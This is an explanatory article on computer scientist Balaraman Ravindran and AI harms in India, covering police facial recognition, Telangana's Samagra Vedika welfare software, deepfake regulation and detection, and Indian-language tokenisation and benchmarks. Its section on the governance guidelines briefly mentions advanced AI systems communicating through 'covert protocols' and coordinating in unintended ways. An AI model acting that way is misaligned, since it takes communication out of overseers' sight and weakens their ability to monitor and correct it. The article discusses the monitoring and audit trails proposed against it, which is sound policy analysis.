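# Balaraman Ravindran on AI harms in India: deepfakes, social bias, languages and public services

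## Who Ravindran is, and his warnings about AI in public services up to 2024

Balaraman Ravindran is a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (IIT Madras), in Chennai, who regularly advises the Indian government on the risks of artificial intelligence. He chaired the committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines, which the government published in November 2025, and he sits on the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. He mostly discusses harms that people in India already face or could soon face. These include deepfakes (synthetic or altered video, images or audio showing a real person doing or saying something they did not), models that repeat prejudices about caste or religion, systems that work badly in Indian languages, and automated decisions by police, courts, hospitals and welfare offices. Much of what he said and co-wrote up to 2024 is about automated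 decisions. Most of his comparisons of such harms with catastrophic risk (very large-scale harm from AI, up to human extinction) came later.

### Career and offices

His own research is in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He has worked on it for more than three decades, according to his IIT Madras faculty page, *Professor Balaraman Ravindran*. He received his doctorate from the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, in 2004, with a thesis on abstraction in reinforcement learning, and became an assistant professor the same year.

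He now heads several bodies at IIT Madras. The Robert Bosch Centre for Data Science and AI dates from 2017 and the Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI from 2024, according to AskIITM, a website about the institute. The Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), which he appears to have headed since April 2023, is the most relevant to this subject. It combines technical work on fairness and explainability with policy analysis.

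His public roles are numerous. These are the ones that bear on AI harms, with the dates that IIT Madras gives:

| Dates | Body | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2023 | Financial technology committee of India's securities regulator | Member |
| 2019–2020 | National task force on cybersecurity for AI | Chair |
| 2023–2025 | Sub-committee on the AI governance guidelines | Chair |
| 2024– | Expert panel for the UK's science report on advanced AI safety | India's official representative |
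| 2024– | AI advisory panel of the state of Telangana | Member |
| Nov 2024–Oct 2025 | Deepfake committee of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) | Member |
| Jan–July 2025 | Reserve Bank of India committee on responsible AI in finance | Member |
| 2026 | Safe and Trusted AI working group, India AI Impact Summit | Chair |
| 2026– | UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Member |

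Sources differ slightly on his role in the summit group. The notes to a podcast by Singh and Ravindran (2026), *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, list him as Co-Chair. The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026 to three-year terms, and they serve in a personal capacity, according to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*. Much of what carries his name is committee work, which is weaker evidence of his own opinion than an interview.

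### The Indian setting

The same software might do different damage in India than elsewhere because of the country's caste system and many languages. Castes are hereditary social groups, traditionally ranked with Brahmins high and Dalits lowest, and a person's caste can often be identified from their surname. The constitution lists 22 languages and people speak many more, so one person's name can be spelled differently across government registers.

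The state also promises subsidised grain to about two-thirds of India's 1.4 billion people, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation published with Al Jazeera. Corrupt officials and false claimants have long drained money from welfare schemes like this one. Over the past decade the central and state governments have tried to stop this with technology, first Aadhaar, a biometric identity number, and then software that judges whether a claimant qualifies.

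### Facial recognition and the police

An early public statement by Ravindran on AI regulation is his interview with the news site Scroll, published on 10 March 2023, just over three months after ChatGPT's release. In *How could AI be regulated without hobbling innovation?*, Nair (2023) asked him about AI, its ethical use and the need for regulation. Scroll filed the piece under facial recognition and ChatGPT.

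Ravindran and colleagues made the detailed case on facial recognition the following year, in joint work between CeRAI and the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a think-tank. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Parthasarathy, Ravindran and colleagues, 2024) starts with how the technology works. A computer receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. A neural network learns from many example faces to pick out simple patterns in the grid, such as edges and corners, and to combine them into eyes, ears and noses. Because the network learns about faces only from these examples, it will be worse at telling apart people of a given complexion or disabled people if the examples include few of them. Police records may also already be skewed by whom the police chose to record, and a system built on them can steer officers back to the same groups.

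The risk of a false match also depends on how the software is used. Verification compares one face with one stored photograph, as when a pensioner proves her identity. Identification, which is what police usually want, compares one face with a whole database and is much more likely to produce false matches. Suppose a system wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 10,000. A single verification will rarely produce a false match, but a search through a million faces will produce about 100. Accuracy is also worse in uncontrolled settings such as streets, where Parthasarathy and colleagues cite figures from 36% to 87%, depending on where the cameras are placed.

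Their main Indian example is Delhi, where the police acquired facial recognition to find missing children, in connection with a court case, and then used it for general policing. The police treated a score of 80% as a positive match. The paper calls that threshold arbitrary and finds no rigorous guardrails against misidentification. The police gave no public reason for choosing 80%, though the choice has serious consequences for suspects. The threshold alone does not show how often they pick out the wrong person, which also depends on the database and on what officers do after a match.

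The companion paper, *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024), which Ravindran wrote with five others, takes a wider view. It lists police facial recognition in four places, face checks for airport passengers and for students who want their exam documents, government chatbots, and software that looks for tax fraud. It repeatedly objects that the people these systems affect have little or no say in how the systems are built. Both papers therefore recommend involving affected people in the decisions. Parthasarathy and colleagues add that officials should first ask whether the task needs AI at all, and should assess the likely impact before deployment. Ravindran raised the problem of hasty deployment again in 2026. Both papers were written jointly, so not every statement in them should be attributed to him.

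### The Mozilla talk

Ravindran made a broader statement in a talk to the Mozilla Responsible Computing Challenge, a programme on teaching ethics to computing students. Kumar, a policy analyst at CeRAI, summarises the talk in *Responsible Computing* and calls it recent. IIT Madras' *Responsible Computing* (2024), evidently the same piece, is dated 25 November 2024, so the talk probably took place that autumn. The summary's wording is Kumar's, not Ravindran's.

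In this account, ChatGPT mattered mainly because it was so easy to use. It put an advanced system into the hands of people who mostly did not understand its risks. Meanwhile AI was entering courtrooms, hospitals and banks, where mistakes can have wide effects. The example was an American tool for predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, which discriminated against Black defendants. (Kumar does not name it, though the description fits COMPAS, a commercial risk score.)

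It is also hard to say what a fair system would be. The design of a health system should take gender into account because it is medically relevant, but gender may be irrelevant to a lender that decides on credit scores. Kumar concludes that standards have to differ by sector and that engineers cannot write them alone. However, a lender can delete gender from its data and still treat women worse, if women have had fewer chances to build up a credit history. The lender would need to know applicants' gender to detect this, even if gender is irrelevant to the lending decision itself, which if anything strengthens the point that no single rule will work.

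The talk's main analogy compared an AI system to a car, with the model as only the engine. Just as a safe car also needs brakes and airbags, a safe AI system needs filters and monitoring on the model's output, complete and accurate data, evaluation after deployment, ways for people to report problems, and suitable standards and laws. An organisation has to put most of these in place around the model, and a better model would not supply them.

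Kumar closes with the point that while the United States might concentrate on racial bias, India also has to consider caste, religion and language. In 2024 this was a suggestion about which biases to look for, as CeRAI had not yet made its own measurements of caste bias in language models. The same year Ravindran and Krishnan Narayanan published a newspaper article titled "AI safety isn't just about preventing a 'rogue AI'", which CeRAI's *Balaraman Ravindran* lists among his publications.

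### A test case: Samagra Vedika

Kumar's summary contains no Indian example of a public system harming the people it serves, though a well-documented one existed by then in the southern state of Telangana. Ravindran does not appear to have cited it, but it is close to what he was warning about.

Samagra Vedika is software that checks whether people qualify for welfare. Posidex Technologies, a private company, developed it, and the Hyderabad police first used it in 2016 to profile people of interest. The state tried it on food cards the same year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018. To hold a food card, a family must earn less than 150,000 rupees a year in the countryside or 200,000 in a city (about $1,800 and $2,400). It must not own a car, and no member may have a regular job or a business such as a shop. The software searches up to 30 government databases for evidence that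 a family doesn't qualify.

It is hard to tell whether a name in the vehicle register belongs to the person claiming rice. Amnesty International (2024) explains the general technique, entity resolution. A program first cleans the records and groups those that might belong together, since comparing each of the state's 380 million records with every other would take too long. It then scores how likely pairs of records are to describe the same person. Samagra Vedika appears to use name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name for this step. Finally, the program combines the matching records into one profile.

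Somebody has to choose the score at which two records count as one person. If it is too low, the software merges strangers' records and may list a poor family as owning someone else's car, while a score that is too high misses real car owners. Amnesty International argues that a government that has paid for such a system will lean towards catching more fraud, because savings justify the cost, and notes that Telangana put savings first when it presented the system to the World Bank. That is a reasonable inference about incentives, but the actual setting is secret.

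Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living, lost her food card in 2016. She applied for renewal, waited four years, and was refused in 2021 because the family supposedly had a car. The software had confused her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. With help from a local charity, she traced the car's real owner. Officials accepted that the match was wrong but then told her that her family's income was too high, which the Pulitzer Center reports was untrue. Another woman, Maher Bee, was also refused a card over a car, although polio had left her husband unable to drive. In November 2023, the state's High Court found her eligible for a card whenever the government next issued them.

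It is harder to say how common such cases are. Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019 and turned down 142,086 new applications, without notice. On 27 April 2022 the Supreme Court told the state that it should have been more cautious and ordered it to check the cancelled cards in the field, The News Minute reported. The state received 491,899 applications for re-verification. By July 2022 it had processed 205,734 and approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed.

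The Pulitzer Center takes this to mean that at least 7.5% of the cards were wrongly rejected, and compares that with the government's statement that the software attached a vehicle or house to the wrong person in under 5% of cases. The comparison is weak, partly because the 7.5% is a share of the people who applied, who may have had better cases than those who did not, or may have been easier to reach. Some of the cancellations date from before Samagra Vedika existed, and the petitioner's lawyer also blamed wrong Aadhaar entries. The government's figure covers only one kind of matching error, whereas the re-verification counted families who qualified, whatever had gone wrong. Still, 15,471 households passed a check that should have been done before their cards were cancelled. If the same share held for all the applications, the total would be about 37,000.

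Jayesh Ranjan, the senior civil servant in Telangana's IT department, rejected the criticism as "misgivings". He said the old system of home visits depended on officials' discretion and bred corruption, while Samagra Vedika was transparent and departmental checks had found "very high levels of accuracy". He has a point about the old system. The CAG's *Performance Audit of Direct Benefit Transfer Scheme ‘Aasara Pensions in Telangana’*, which covers a different scheme, reports that 32 of 480 pension recipients surveyed by state auditors were ineligible by their own statement. His claim of transparency is much weaker. His department refused to release the source code or even the data formats, because the company had rights over them. Amnesty International spent 2023 trying to test Posidex's general matching product with invented records, but gave up because access cost too much.

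Officials could overrule Samagra Vedika's software if they gave reasons and evidence, but in practice they often sided with it even when a claimant brought proof. This suggests that Ravindran's list of safeguards should also include someone with both the authority and the inclination to use them. The case provides no evidence about caste or religion. Amnesty International suspected that the errors might fall more heavily on some groups, but it could not find out without access. In January 2024 the state was using the same technology to issue new ration cards, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024).

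Ravindran is connected to the state's AI policy, if not to this system. CeRAI's *Advisory Activities* lists him as a member of Telangana's Responsible AI Working Committee, which is meant to help the government adopt AI ethically. Jayesh Ranjan chairs the committee.

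## Deepfakes and India's AI governance guidelines, 2023 to 2026

At the national level, two committees in turn worked on India's AI governance guidelines, and Ravindran chaired both.

### From advisory group to guidelines

On 25 September 2023 MeitY formed an advisory group on AI regulation under the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, with Ravindran as a member. On 9 November it added a six-person subcommittee and made him its chair. The subcommittee had to find gaps in the existing rules and recommend guidelines for trustworthy AI, with a first draft due in six weeks. Both founding memos appear in the Delhi High Court's 2024 order in *Chaitanya Rohilla versus Union of India*, a case about deepfakes.

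On 23 November 2023, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, met the large social media companies, called deepfakes "a threat to democracy" and promised new regulation, according to Outlook Business's *IT Ministry To Draft Regulations On Deepfakes*.

The subcommittee's report came out on 6 January 2025, according to the Centre for Internet & Society, a research group that commented on it. Lexplosion's *MeitY invites public comments on AI Governance Guidelines* summarises the report as listing four areas that need a gap analysis. Deepfakes and other malicious content come first, ahead of cybersecurity, intellectual property and bias, though the order is weak evidence of priorities. MeitY first asked for comments by 27 January. By mid-February the deadline was 27 February, according to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Report on AI governance guidelines* (2025).

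More than 2,500 submissions arrived from government bodies, universities, think-tanks, companies and individuals. In July 2025 MeitY appointed a drafting committee to review them, again headed by Ravindran, and on 5 November it published the resulting *India AI Governance Guidelines*. The committee had eleven members, many of them officials, and Ravindran was not its lead writer, so the text is a poor guide to his own opinions. It does have one visible link to his research. The committee recommends a national database of AI incidents, and the notes cite a forthcoming paper by Ravindran and Geetha Raju on how India should report them.

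### Risks in the guidelines

The committee sorts the risks of AI into six categories:

| Category | Examples the committee gives |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Deepfakes, poisoned training data, attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Bias and discrimination | Inaccurate data in a decision about someone's future employment |
| Transparency failures | Developing an AI system with personal data but without consent |
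| Systemic risks | Market concentration, geopolitical instability |
| Loss of control | Disruption of public order and safety |
| National security | Disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons |

The committee does not rank them, but its language about deepfakes is unusually strong given that it mostly prefers voluntary measures. It calls harmful deepfakes "a growing menace to society" and wants immediate action, starting with an expert group to develop global standards for establishing where content came from. It adds that women are the main victims of sexual deepfakes.

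The guidelines treat bias as a separate category, and one of their seven guiding principles is "Fairness and Equity". The committee also wants developers to have standard Indian datasets for testing whether a system is fair. An annex matches seven kinds of harm with the laws that already cover them. The laws listed for discrimination by recruitment software include the act against atrocities on Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (the official categories for Dalits and for indigenous groups). The annex, which is only illustrative, has no entry for wrongful refusals of welfare like those under Telangana's Samagra Vedika.

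The committee treats loss of control mainly as a problem of engineering and supervision. It recommends that people review AI decisions at critical points and be able to overrule them. For systems that act too fast for human review, such as those used in algorithmic trading, it suggests automatic circuit breakers. It also considers the more speculative danger that advanced systems might communicate through "covert protocols" and coordinate in unintended ways, and asks for monitoring standards and audit trails.

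Under the guidelines, regulators should give priority to cases of "real and present harm" or a threat to life, livelihood or well-being, and should avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless these are necessary. Another of the seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", means that responsible innovation should take precedence over caution when all else is equal.

The committee calls for a risk assessment framework based on Indian evidence to find out which harms are common in India. The incident database would supply much of that evidence. Local databases, run by sector regulators or other authorised bodies, would feed a national one, and organisations could report their own failures without the threat of penalties. This is sensible, but the database will mostly contain harms that people recognise as involving AI. For example, a family that loses its food card cannot report an AI incident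 if it doesn't know software was behind the loss.

The committee also says that any organisation that deploys AI should have a complaints channel, separate from the database. It wants these channels to be easy to see, available in several languages and reasonably quick, and it wants people to be able to use them without fear of retaliation. In its recommendations, it asks the government to make them mandatory. It says less about who would have the power to reverse a decision and whether they would use it, which was the difficulty in Telangana.

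### The deepfake committee

While the government was still examining the subcommittee's report, the Delhi High Court was hearing petitions about deepfakes. Chaitanya Rohilla, a lawyer, wanted the government to regulate AI and block websites that offer deepfakes. Rajat Sharma, a television journalist, sued after a manipulated video showed him giving false medical advice. Kanchan Nagar, a model, joined them on behalf of artists whose faces and work might be exploited by companies.

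MeitY created its deepfake committee on 20 November 2024, the day before a Delhi High Court hearing. Its memo listed nine places and assigned most of them to representatives of offices or organisations, such as the ministry's cybersecurity division. Ravindran was the only person it named. At the hearing, the court gave the government a week to name the other members. It told the committee to study foreign law, including the European Union's, and to hear from platforms, telecom companies, victims and websites that provide deepfakes. The judges hoped for a report within three months.

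The court received an interim status report on 24 March 2025. According to ThePrint's *AI-driven scams & deepfakes targeting women on the rise* (2025), the report said that AI-assisted scams had increased since the recent elections and that deepfakes of women had increased during state elections. It added that "deepfake" had no fixed definition and that fake audio was hard to detect. The committee had discussed mandatory labels, consent, content moderation and public education, and proposed to study complaints made in 2024 for patterns in who the victims were and what the perpetrators wanted.

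The companies it consulted mostly described the limits of their own responsibility. Airtel and Vodafone said they only carried data and acted on government orders. X said it took down deceptive synthetic media under its existing policy. Meta pointed to its labels for AI content and warned that no single actor could solve the problem.

The committee had met only twice by then, and the government's lawyer asked for three more months, according to The Week's *Deepfakes Delhi HC grants panel 3 months for comprehensive report* (2025). Storyboard18's *Delhi HC grants MeitY panel 3 months for detailed report on deepfake* reports that the judges agreed and said they expected the report by the next hearing, on 21 July. No final report appears to be public.

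### Watermarks, provenance records and detectors

Most proposals for dealing with deepfakes depend on being able to tell synthetic content from real content. Broadly, either the software that generates the content can mark it at creation, or someone else can examine it later for signs of manipulation.

A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. Google's SynthID, for example, slightly changes pixel values in a pattern that people cannot see but a matching detector can find, as Shaastra's *Believe it or not* explains. A provenance record is information attached to the file. C2PA, an industry standard, specifies how to record who created an image, when, and how they changed it afterwards.

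Editing or resharing a file can easily strip out its provenance records. Watermarks are harder to lose by accident, but Meta told the deepfake committee that sophisticated actors can easily remove them. The larger problem is that anyone with enough skill can download an open model and run it without the watermarking step, so a missing watermark does not show that a video is real. If viewers get used to labels on AI content, they may even trust an unlabelled fake more than before.

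Detectors don't need the maker's cooperation. Some are neural networks trained on many real and fake examples. Others look for a specific physical sign. Shaastra gives the example of blood flow, which changes with expression and speech and slightly alters how much light each part of the face reflects. Software can check a video for these changes. MeitY has funded several detection tools, including FakeCheck, an offline desktop program that its developers gave to some law enforcement agencies, including police, for testing. Another project, on fake speech, had a budget of only about 4.8 million rupees (under $60,000) for three years.

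Deepfake detectors miss some fakes and flag some genuine media as fake. *Synthetic Media and Deepfakes*, an explainer that Ravindran co-wrote with Arunn, Singh and others, adds that most detection models are trained on data from the Global North (roughly, the richer countries) and so work less well elsewhere. Detectors are particularly weak on audio. Tools struggle to identify AI-generated speech mixed with background noise or music, according to the World Economic Forum (2024).

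Arunn and colleagues also mention that the ratio of fake to real content differs between research and actual use. This ratio strongly affects how many of the clips a detector flags are actually fake. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real clips. In a laboratory test where half the clips are fake, 95% of the clips it flags will be fake. But if only one clip in 100 is fake, then among 10,000 clips it will flag 95 fakes and 495 real ones, so a platform that automatically deleted every flagged clip would mainly delete real videos.

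Arunn and colleagues therefore recommend combining several detectors with ordinary checks of where a clip came from, including the judgement of fact-checkers. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) also concludes that no single approach will be enough, and warns that marking and tracking content can create privacy risks. Police could use records meant for tracing fraudsters to identify satirists as well.

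### The advisories of March 2024

Ravindran seems to have raised the weakness of watermarks in his 2024 Mozilla talk. According to Kumar's summary, the Indian government issued an advisory requiring watermarks on AI-generated content, then withdrew it within a few days, after many AI experts said the requirement would not work well. The episode served as an example of poor communication between AI developers and lawmakers.

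The advisory described here is evidently MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), dated 1 March, but the description is not quite accurate. MeitY told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users. It also asked them to label content that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake, or to embed a permanent identifier meant to trace the software, platform or person behind it. Platforms had 15 days to report on what they had done.

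On 15 March MeitY issued a replacement that dropped the need for permission and the status reports, according to IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*. The new advisory kept the labelling clause in almost the same words, as quoted by Khan (2024) in *MeitY revises advisory on AI and removes requirement of consent*. So the government did withdraw the original document after two weeks, but it kept the clause that Kumar describes as the reason for the withdrawal.

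The criticism that IAPP (an association of privacy professionals) reports was mainly about the permission requirement. Experts worried that it would stifle start-ups, and complained that MeitY had not defined terms such as "untested" and "Indian Internet". A minister then said on X that start-ups were exempt, which added to the confusion. Some experts may well have doubted the watermarks too, with good reason. It is impossible to tell whether Ravindran or Kumar conflated the two issues. The general complaint about communication still holds after this correction, since the government had to revise its demands within two weeks. Neither advisory was binding law.

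### How much harm deepfakes do in India

Ravindran has apparently said very little about deepfakes in his own name, and statements by him alone on their use in elections or fraud are hard to find. Kumar's summary of the Mozilla talk mentions deepfakes in passing, in a list of AI failures that also includes ChatGPT's invented facts. His fullest treatment of the subject is the explainer he wrote with three colleagues in October 2025 or later, which mostly surveys cases and laws.

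The survey covers sexual abuse, politics and fraud. During the 2024 general election, two viral videos appeared to show the film stars Ranveer Singh and Aamir Khan campaigning for the Congress party, and both men complained to the police. The cricketer Sachin Tendulkar took action over a deepfake in which he seemed to endorse a gaming company. On pornography, Arunn and colleagues repeat Pi-Labs' figures that 98% of online deepfake content was explicit and that adult deepfakes had increased by 500% since 2022. Pi-Labs runs a deepfake detection platform, so it stands to gain if the problem looks large. Neither figure measures how many people in India have been harmed by deepfakes.

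The evidence on elections is better and fairly reassuring. During the 2024 election, about a third of the material that people sent to the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, an Indian group that checks suspicious clips, was about the election. But the World Economic Forum article reports fewer deepfakes in that period and more ordinary videos with a synthetic soundtrack. Several studies concluded that fears about AI misinformation in the campaigns were overblown, according to WACC's *Deepfakes, cloned voices, and digital media literacy*. A University of Texas paper that Arunn and colleagues cite also found less deepfake misinformation than predicted, although cloned voices were common and campaigns mostly did not label them.

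Deepfake fraud may do more damage than sexual deepfakes, but these sources are not enough to establish that. In one quarter, most of the manipulated media that reached the Deepfakes Analysis Unit used famous people to promote fake gaming apps and financial platforms, which fits the status report's account of rising scams. But people choose what to send to the unit, and they may be much more willing to forward a suspicious celebrity advertisement than a sexual deepfake of themselves. Official statistics on victims and losses would help, and the deepfake committee's idea of studying the 2024 complaints was an easy way to start.

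### Existing law and the 2026 rules

In its guidelines, the committee concludes that India does not need a separate AI law at this stage. Section 66D of the Information Technology Act already punishes cheating by impersonation through a computer, and the criminal code covers forgery, defamation and obscene material. Stealing money is a crime whether or not the thief uses a cloned voice. The committee attributes many of the remaining problems to slow and unpredictable enforcement.

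Others thought this left gaps. Mumtaz Bhalla, a lawyer for one of the petitioners, told ThePrint that the existing laws were inadequate because nobody could have thought of deepfakes when those laws were made. That is a weak argument on its own, as a law against fraud does not have to foresee every method of committing it. In its comments on the January 2025 report, the Indian non-profit IT for Change suggested that India take inspiration from Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which obliges those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. Unlike a ban on impersonation, this rule applies before anyone has suffered harm, and it covers videos that mislead people without defrauding or defaming anybody.

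The committee partly accepted the point. It called for an urgent review of the relevant laws and left room for "additional legal measures" against deepfakes if the proposed AI Governance Group, which would coordinate policy across ministries, found them necessary. It also said that platforms' legal immunity for what their users post probably does not cover many systems that generate content themselves. If courts agree, the companies behind these systems could be liable for the content the systems produce.

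In October 2025, the month before the guidelines came out, MeitY published draft amendments to the IT Rules, which govern online platforms. According to LiveLaw's *Deepfakes & Deception*, the draft defined "synthetically generated information" and proposed conspicuous labels, embedded metadata and user declarations, with extra duties for the largest platforms. The ministry notified the final version on 10 February 2026, and its *Corrigenda* (2026) corrected the references to the criminal codes two weeks later. The amended rules also set shorter deadlines for taking down harmful synthetic content, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government summary.

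The rules amount to a compromise between the two positions. They impose roughly the disclosure duties IT for Change wanted, but do so by amending rules under a law from 2000, as the committee preferred. These duties may do little against fraud, since scammers will not declare that a video is fake and can use software that adds no watermark. Faster removal should help more when someone has put a woman's face into a pornographic video, because more people can copy it every hour it stays online. But it also gives platforms less time to check complaints, and the available detectors are not accurate enough to replace those checks.

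MeitY has also discussed a broader framework with Meta, Google, OpenAI and other companies. The meeting lasted just under an hour and covered deepfakes and the use of bots to amplify messages. ThePrint reported that MeitY had no draft regulation to show the companies and invited written suggestions.

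## Indian languages and social bias in AI models, 2025 to 2026

The guidelines call for standard Indian datasets to test whether AI systems are fair. Ravindran had already argued for such datasets in print. In 2025, he and Krishnan Narayanan wrote *AI models for India* for Shaastra, IIT Madras' magazine. It is mostly about industrial strategy, but it also explains why AI may fail people who speak Indian languages. Later that year, he and four colleagues published their own test for Indian stereotypes.

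### The Shaastra column

In their column, Ravindran and Narayanan want India to build its own foundation models (large general models that others can adapt) for critical areas such as healthcare and national security, and to rely on foreign ones for less sensitive work. The best-known obstacle is a lack of data. The Chinese company DeepSeek needed more than a trillion tokens (units of text, often parts of words) to train its base model, and many Indian languages have far less digital text than that. Ravindran and Narayanan therefore recommend starting with smaller models for narrow tasks, which are cheaper to run but often worse at reasoning.

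Ravindran and Narayanan also object to testing models with datasets merely translated from English, because these miss how native speakers talk. They want developers to train systems on regional dialects and accents as well as on the main languages. They write that India has its own notions of fairness and its own stereotypes, which extends the contrast Ravindran drew in his Mozilla talk between race in America and caste in India. They give no example of a model getting caste wrong.

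People who collect speech support the point about dialects. Prasanta Ghosh, who leads a recording project at the Indian Institute of Science, told Shaastra's *AI for India* (2026) that the Telugu spoken in Visakhapatnam is very different from that spoken in Anantapur, so his team collected speech by district instead of by language. The language people say they speak can also be misleading, since some Angika speakers say they speak the better-known Maithili. Most Indian users talk to their phones instead of typing, so a system that can't follow their accent may be useless to them. AI models can also misunderstand local words. When asked how to cook "hari ba", which is what the Ho people of Jharkhand call the flowers of the amaltas tree, an AI model explained how to make a vegetable stir-fry with a similar name.

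### Tokenisation

In the column, Ravindran and Narayanan argue that tokenisation, the step that cuts text into tokens before a model processes it, needs rules for each language. English uses "book" as both subject and object, but in Tamil a book is *puttakam* as the subject and *puttakattai* as the object, while "of the book" is *puttakattin*. A token that meant only "book" would lose these distinctions. In Hindi, they worry that separating *khel* from the rest of *khel raha hai* ("is playing") would hide that the action is continuous.

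In these examples, each token is a whole word, but most current models use byte-pair encoding. The developer starts with single bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is big enough. This method preserves the case endings, because the tokens of *puttakattai* still spell out the whole word. It also doesn't matter much if *khel* and *raha hai* are separate tokens, since the model processes each token in the context of the earlier ones.

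Tokenizers, which split text into pieces called tokens, are usually built from a sample of mostly English text. They keep common English words as single tokens but split Tamil words into many small pieces. Companies charge by the token, and models take longer to process more tokens and can only take in a limited number at once, so Tamil speakers pay more, wait longer and have to submit shorter documents.

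To measure this, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, ran 2,009 sentences through nine public tokenisers in English and in 25 combinations of Indian language and script. These are some of their results, as multiples of the tokens that the same tokeniser needs for English:

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Sarvam 30B and 105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
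| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Punjabi | 7.92 | 2.62 | 1.54 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

GPT-5 uses the same tokeniser as GPT-4o. By the time the column appeared, OpenAI had removed most of the penalty for all of these languages except Santali, whose penalty grew slightly. Odia still takes five times as many tokens as English, and some other developers' tokenisers need even more. One of Mistral's needs about 18 tokens for an average Odia word, according to *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026).

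Sarvam, an Indian company, also uses byte-pair encoding in its tokenisers, so they didn't need special grammatical rules to represent Indian languages in far fewer tokens. Most of the improvement probably comes from having more Indian-language text in the sample used to train them.

Ravindran and Narayanan's claim about where the cuts fall is better supported. A useful split of *puttakattai* would separate the stem from the ending, so that the model could recognise the same ending on other nouns. Arimbur and colleagues compared the tokenisers' cuts with a reference set of Hindi and Marathi words already divided into meaningful parts. Of the cuts GPT-4o's tokeniser made inside Hindi words, only 20% fell at a boundary between parts, and no tokeniser did better than 35% in either language. Cutting after every character would score about 14%. Arimbur and colleagues did not include Tamil or test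 whether better splits make a model more accurate.

They also estimated the cost of a hypothetical customer-service bot that handles 100,000 chats a month. On GPT-4o it would cost about 57,000 rupees ($600) in English, 112,000 in Tamil and 284,000 in Odia. The Tamil bot would cost about 5,300 rupees on Sarvam 105B, mainly because Sarvam charges far less per token. For a government office on a budget, the choice of model therefore affects the cost more than the token penalty does.

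The figures are based on formal translations, the kind of material criticised in the column, and ordinary conversation may give different results. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters mixed with English, and GPT-4o's tokeniser needs only 1.28 times as many tokens for this as for English. Arimbur and colleagues have also built a tokeniser, so they have an interest in showing that the problem is serious, though they published their code and raw counts.

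### How far the language gap has closed

A model with an efficient tokeniser can still perform poorly, and performance tests give rather different results from tokeniser comparisons. In *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), a test of factual knowledge in ten languages, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B scored 66.9% in Hindi and 62.2% in English. Tamil was its worst language, at 56.9%. In the first version of the test, every model had done better in English than in any Indian language. Sarvam 30B still did in the second, scoring 48.7% in English and 33.2% in Tamil.

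Other tasks show a gap that is smaller than it used to be but still there. *IndicDBBench* (2026) tests whether a model can turn a question into a working database query:

| Model | English | Average of five Indian languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.2% | 48.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.8% | 44.3% |
| Sarvam 105B | 20.0% | 13.0% |

The three models each lost between six and seven points, which was about a third of Sarvam 105B's English score but about an eighth of each OpenAI model's. An older Google model, Gemma 3 27B, lost 18.6 points on the same questions.

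Gemma 4 31B also did better than the much larger Sarvam 105B in *VakyArth* (2026), which tests whether models understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Gemma scored 0.86 out of 1 on the multiple-choice questions, compared with Sarvam's 0.77, and it translated better, although Google had not trained it specifically for Indian languages. Models translated Tamil and Malayalam worse than Hindi and Punjabi, most likely because they were trained on less Tamil and Malayalam text.

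In the major Indian languages, the newest general models have closed most of the gap, and Indian models trail them there too. Indian models are further behind on hard general questions. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic problems, Sarvam 105B scored 11.2% with tools and Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7%.

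This weakens one reason for building Indian models, but there are others. Shaastra reports that in June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models. Ravindran and Narayanan had this sort of event in mind when they warned against relying on foreign systems for critical work. The tests above also concentrate on the standard forms of widely spoken languages, so they provide little evidence about Ho speakers or farmers with strong accents.

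Indian developers have built much of what the column asked for. The government-funded project BharatGen has trained its Param2 model on English and all 22 languages listed in the constitution, and *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch mainly for Tamil. In September 2026 Bodhan AI, a centre at IIT Madras, released four open models with the research group AI4Bharat. One recognises speech in 27 Indian languages and another reads text from images in 23, according to Deccan Chronicle's *IIT Madras' CoE Rolls Out Four AI Models for Indian Languages* (2026).

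### IndiCASA

A model that writes perfect Tamil could still assume that a Dalit family lives in a hut. On 7 October 2025, Ravindran's centre, CeRAI, launched a dataset for detecting such assumptions, according to IIT Madras (2025). *IndiCASA* (Santhosh, Govind and colleagues, 2025), which Ravindran co-wrote with four others, explains how the dataset works.

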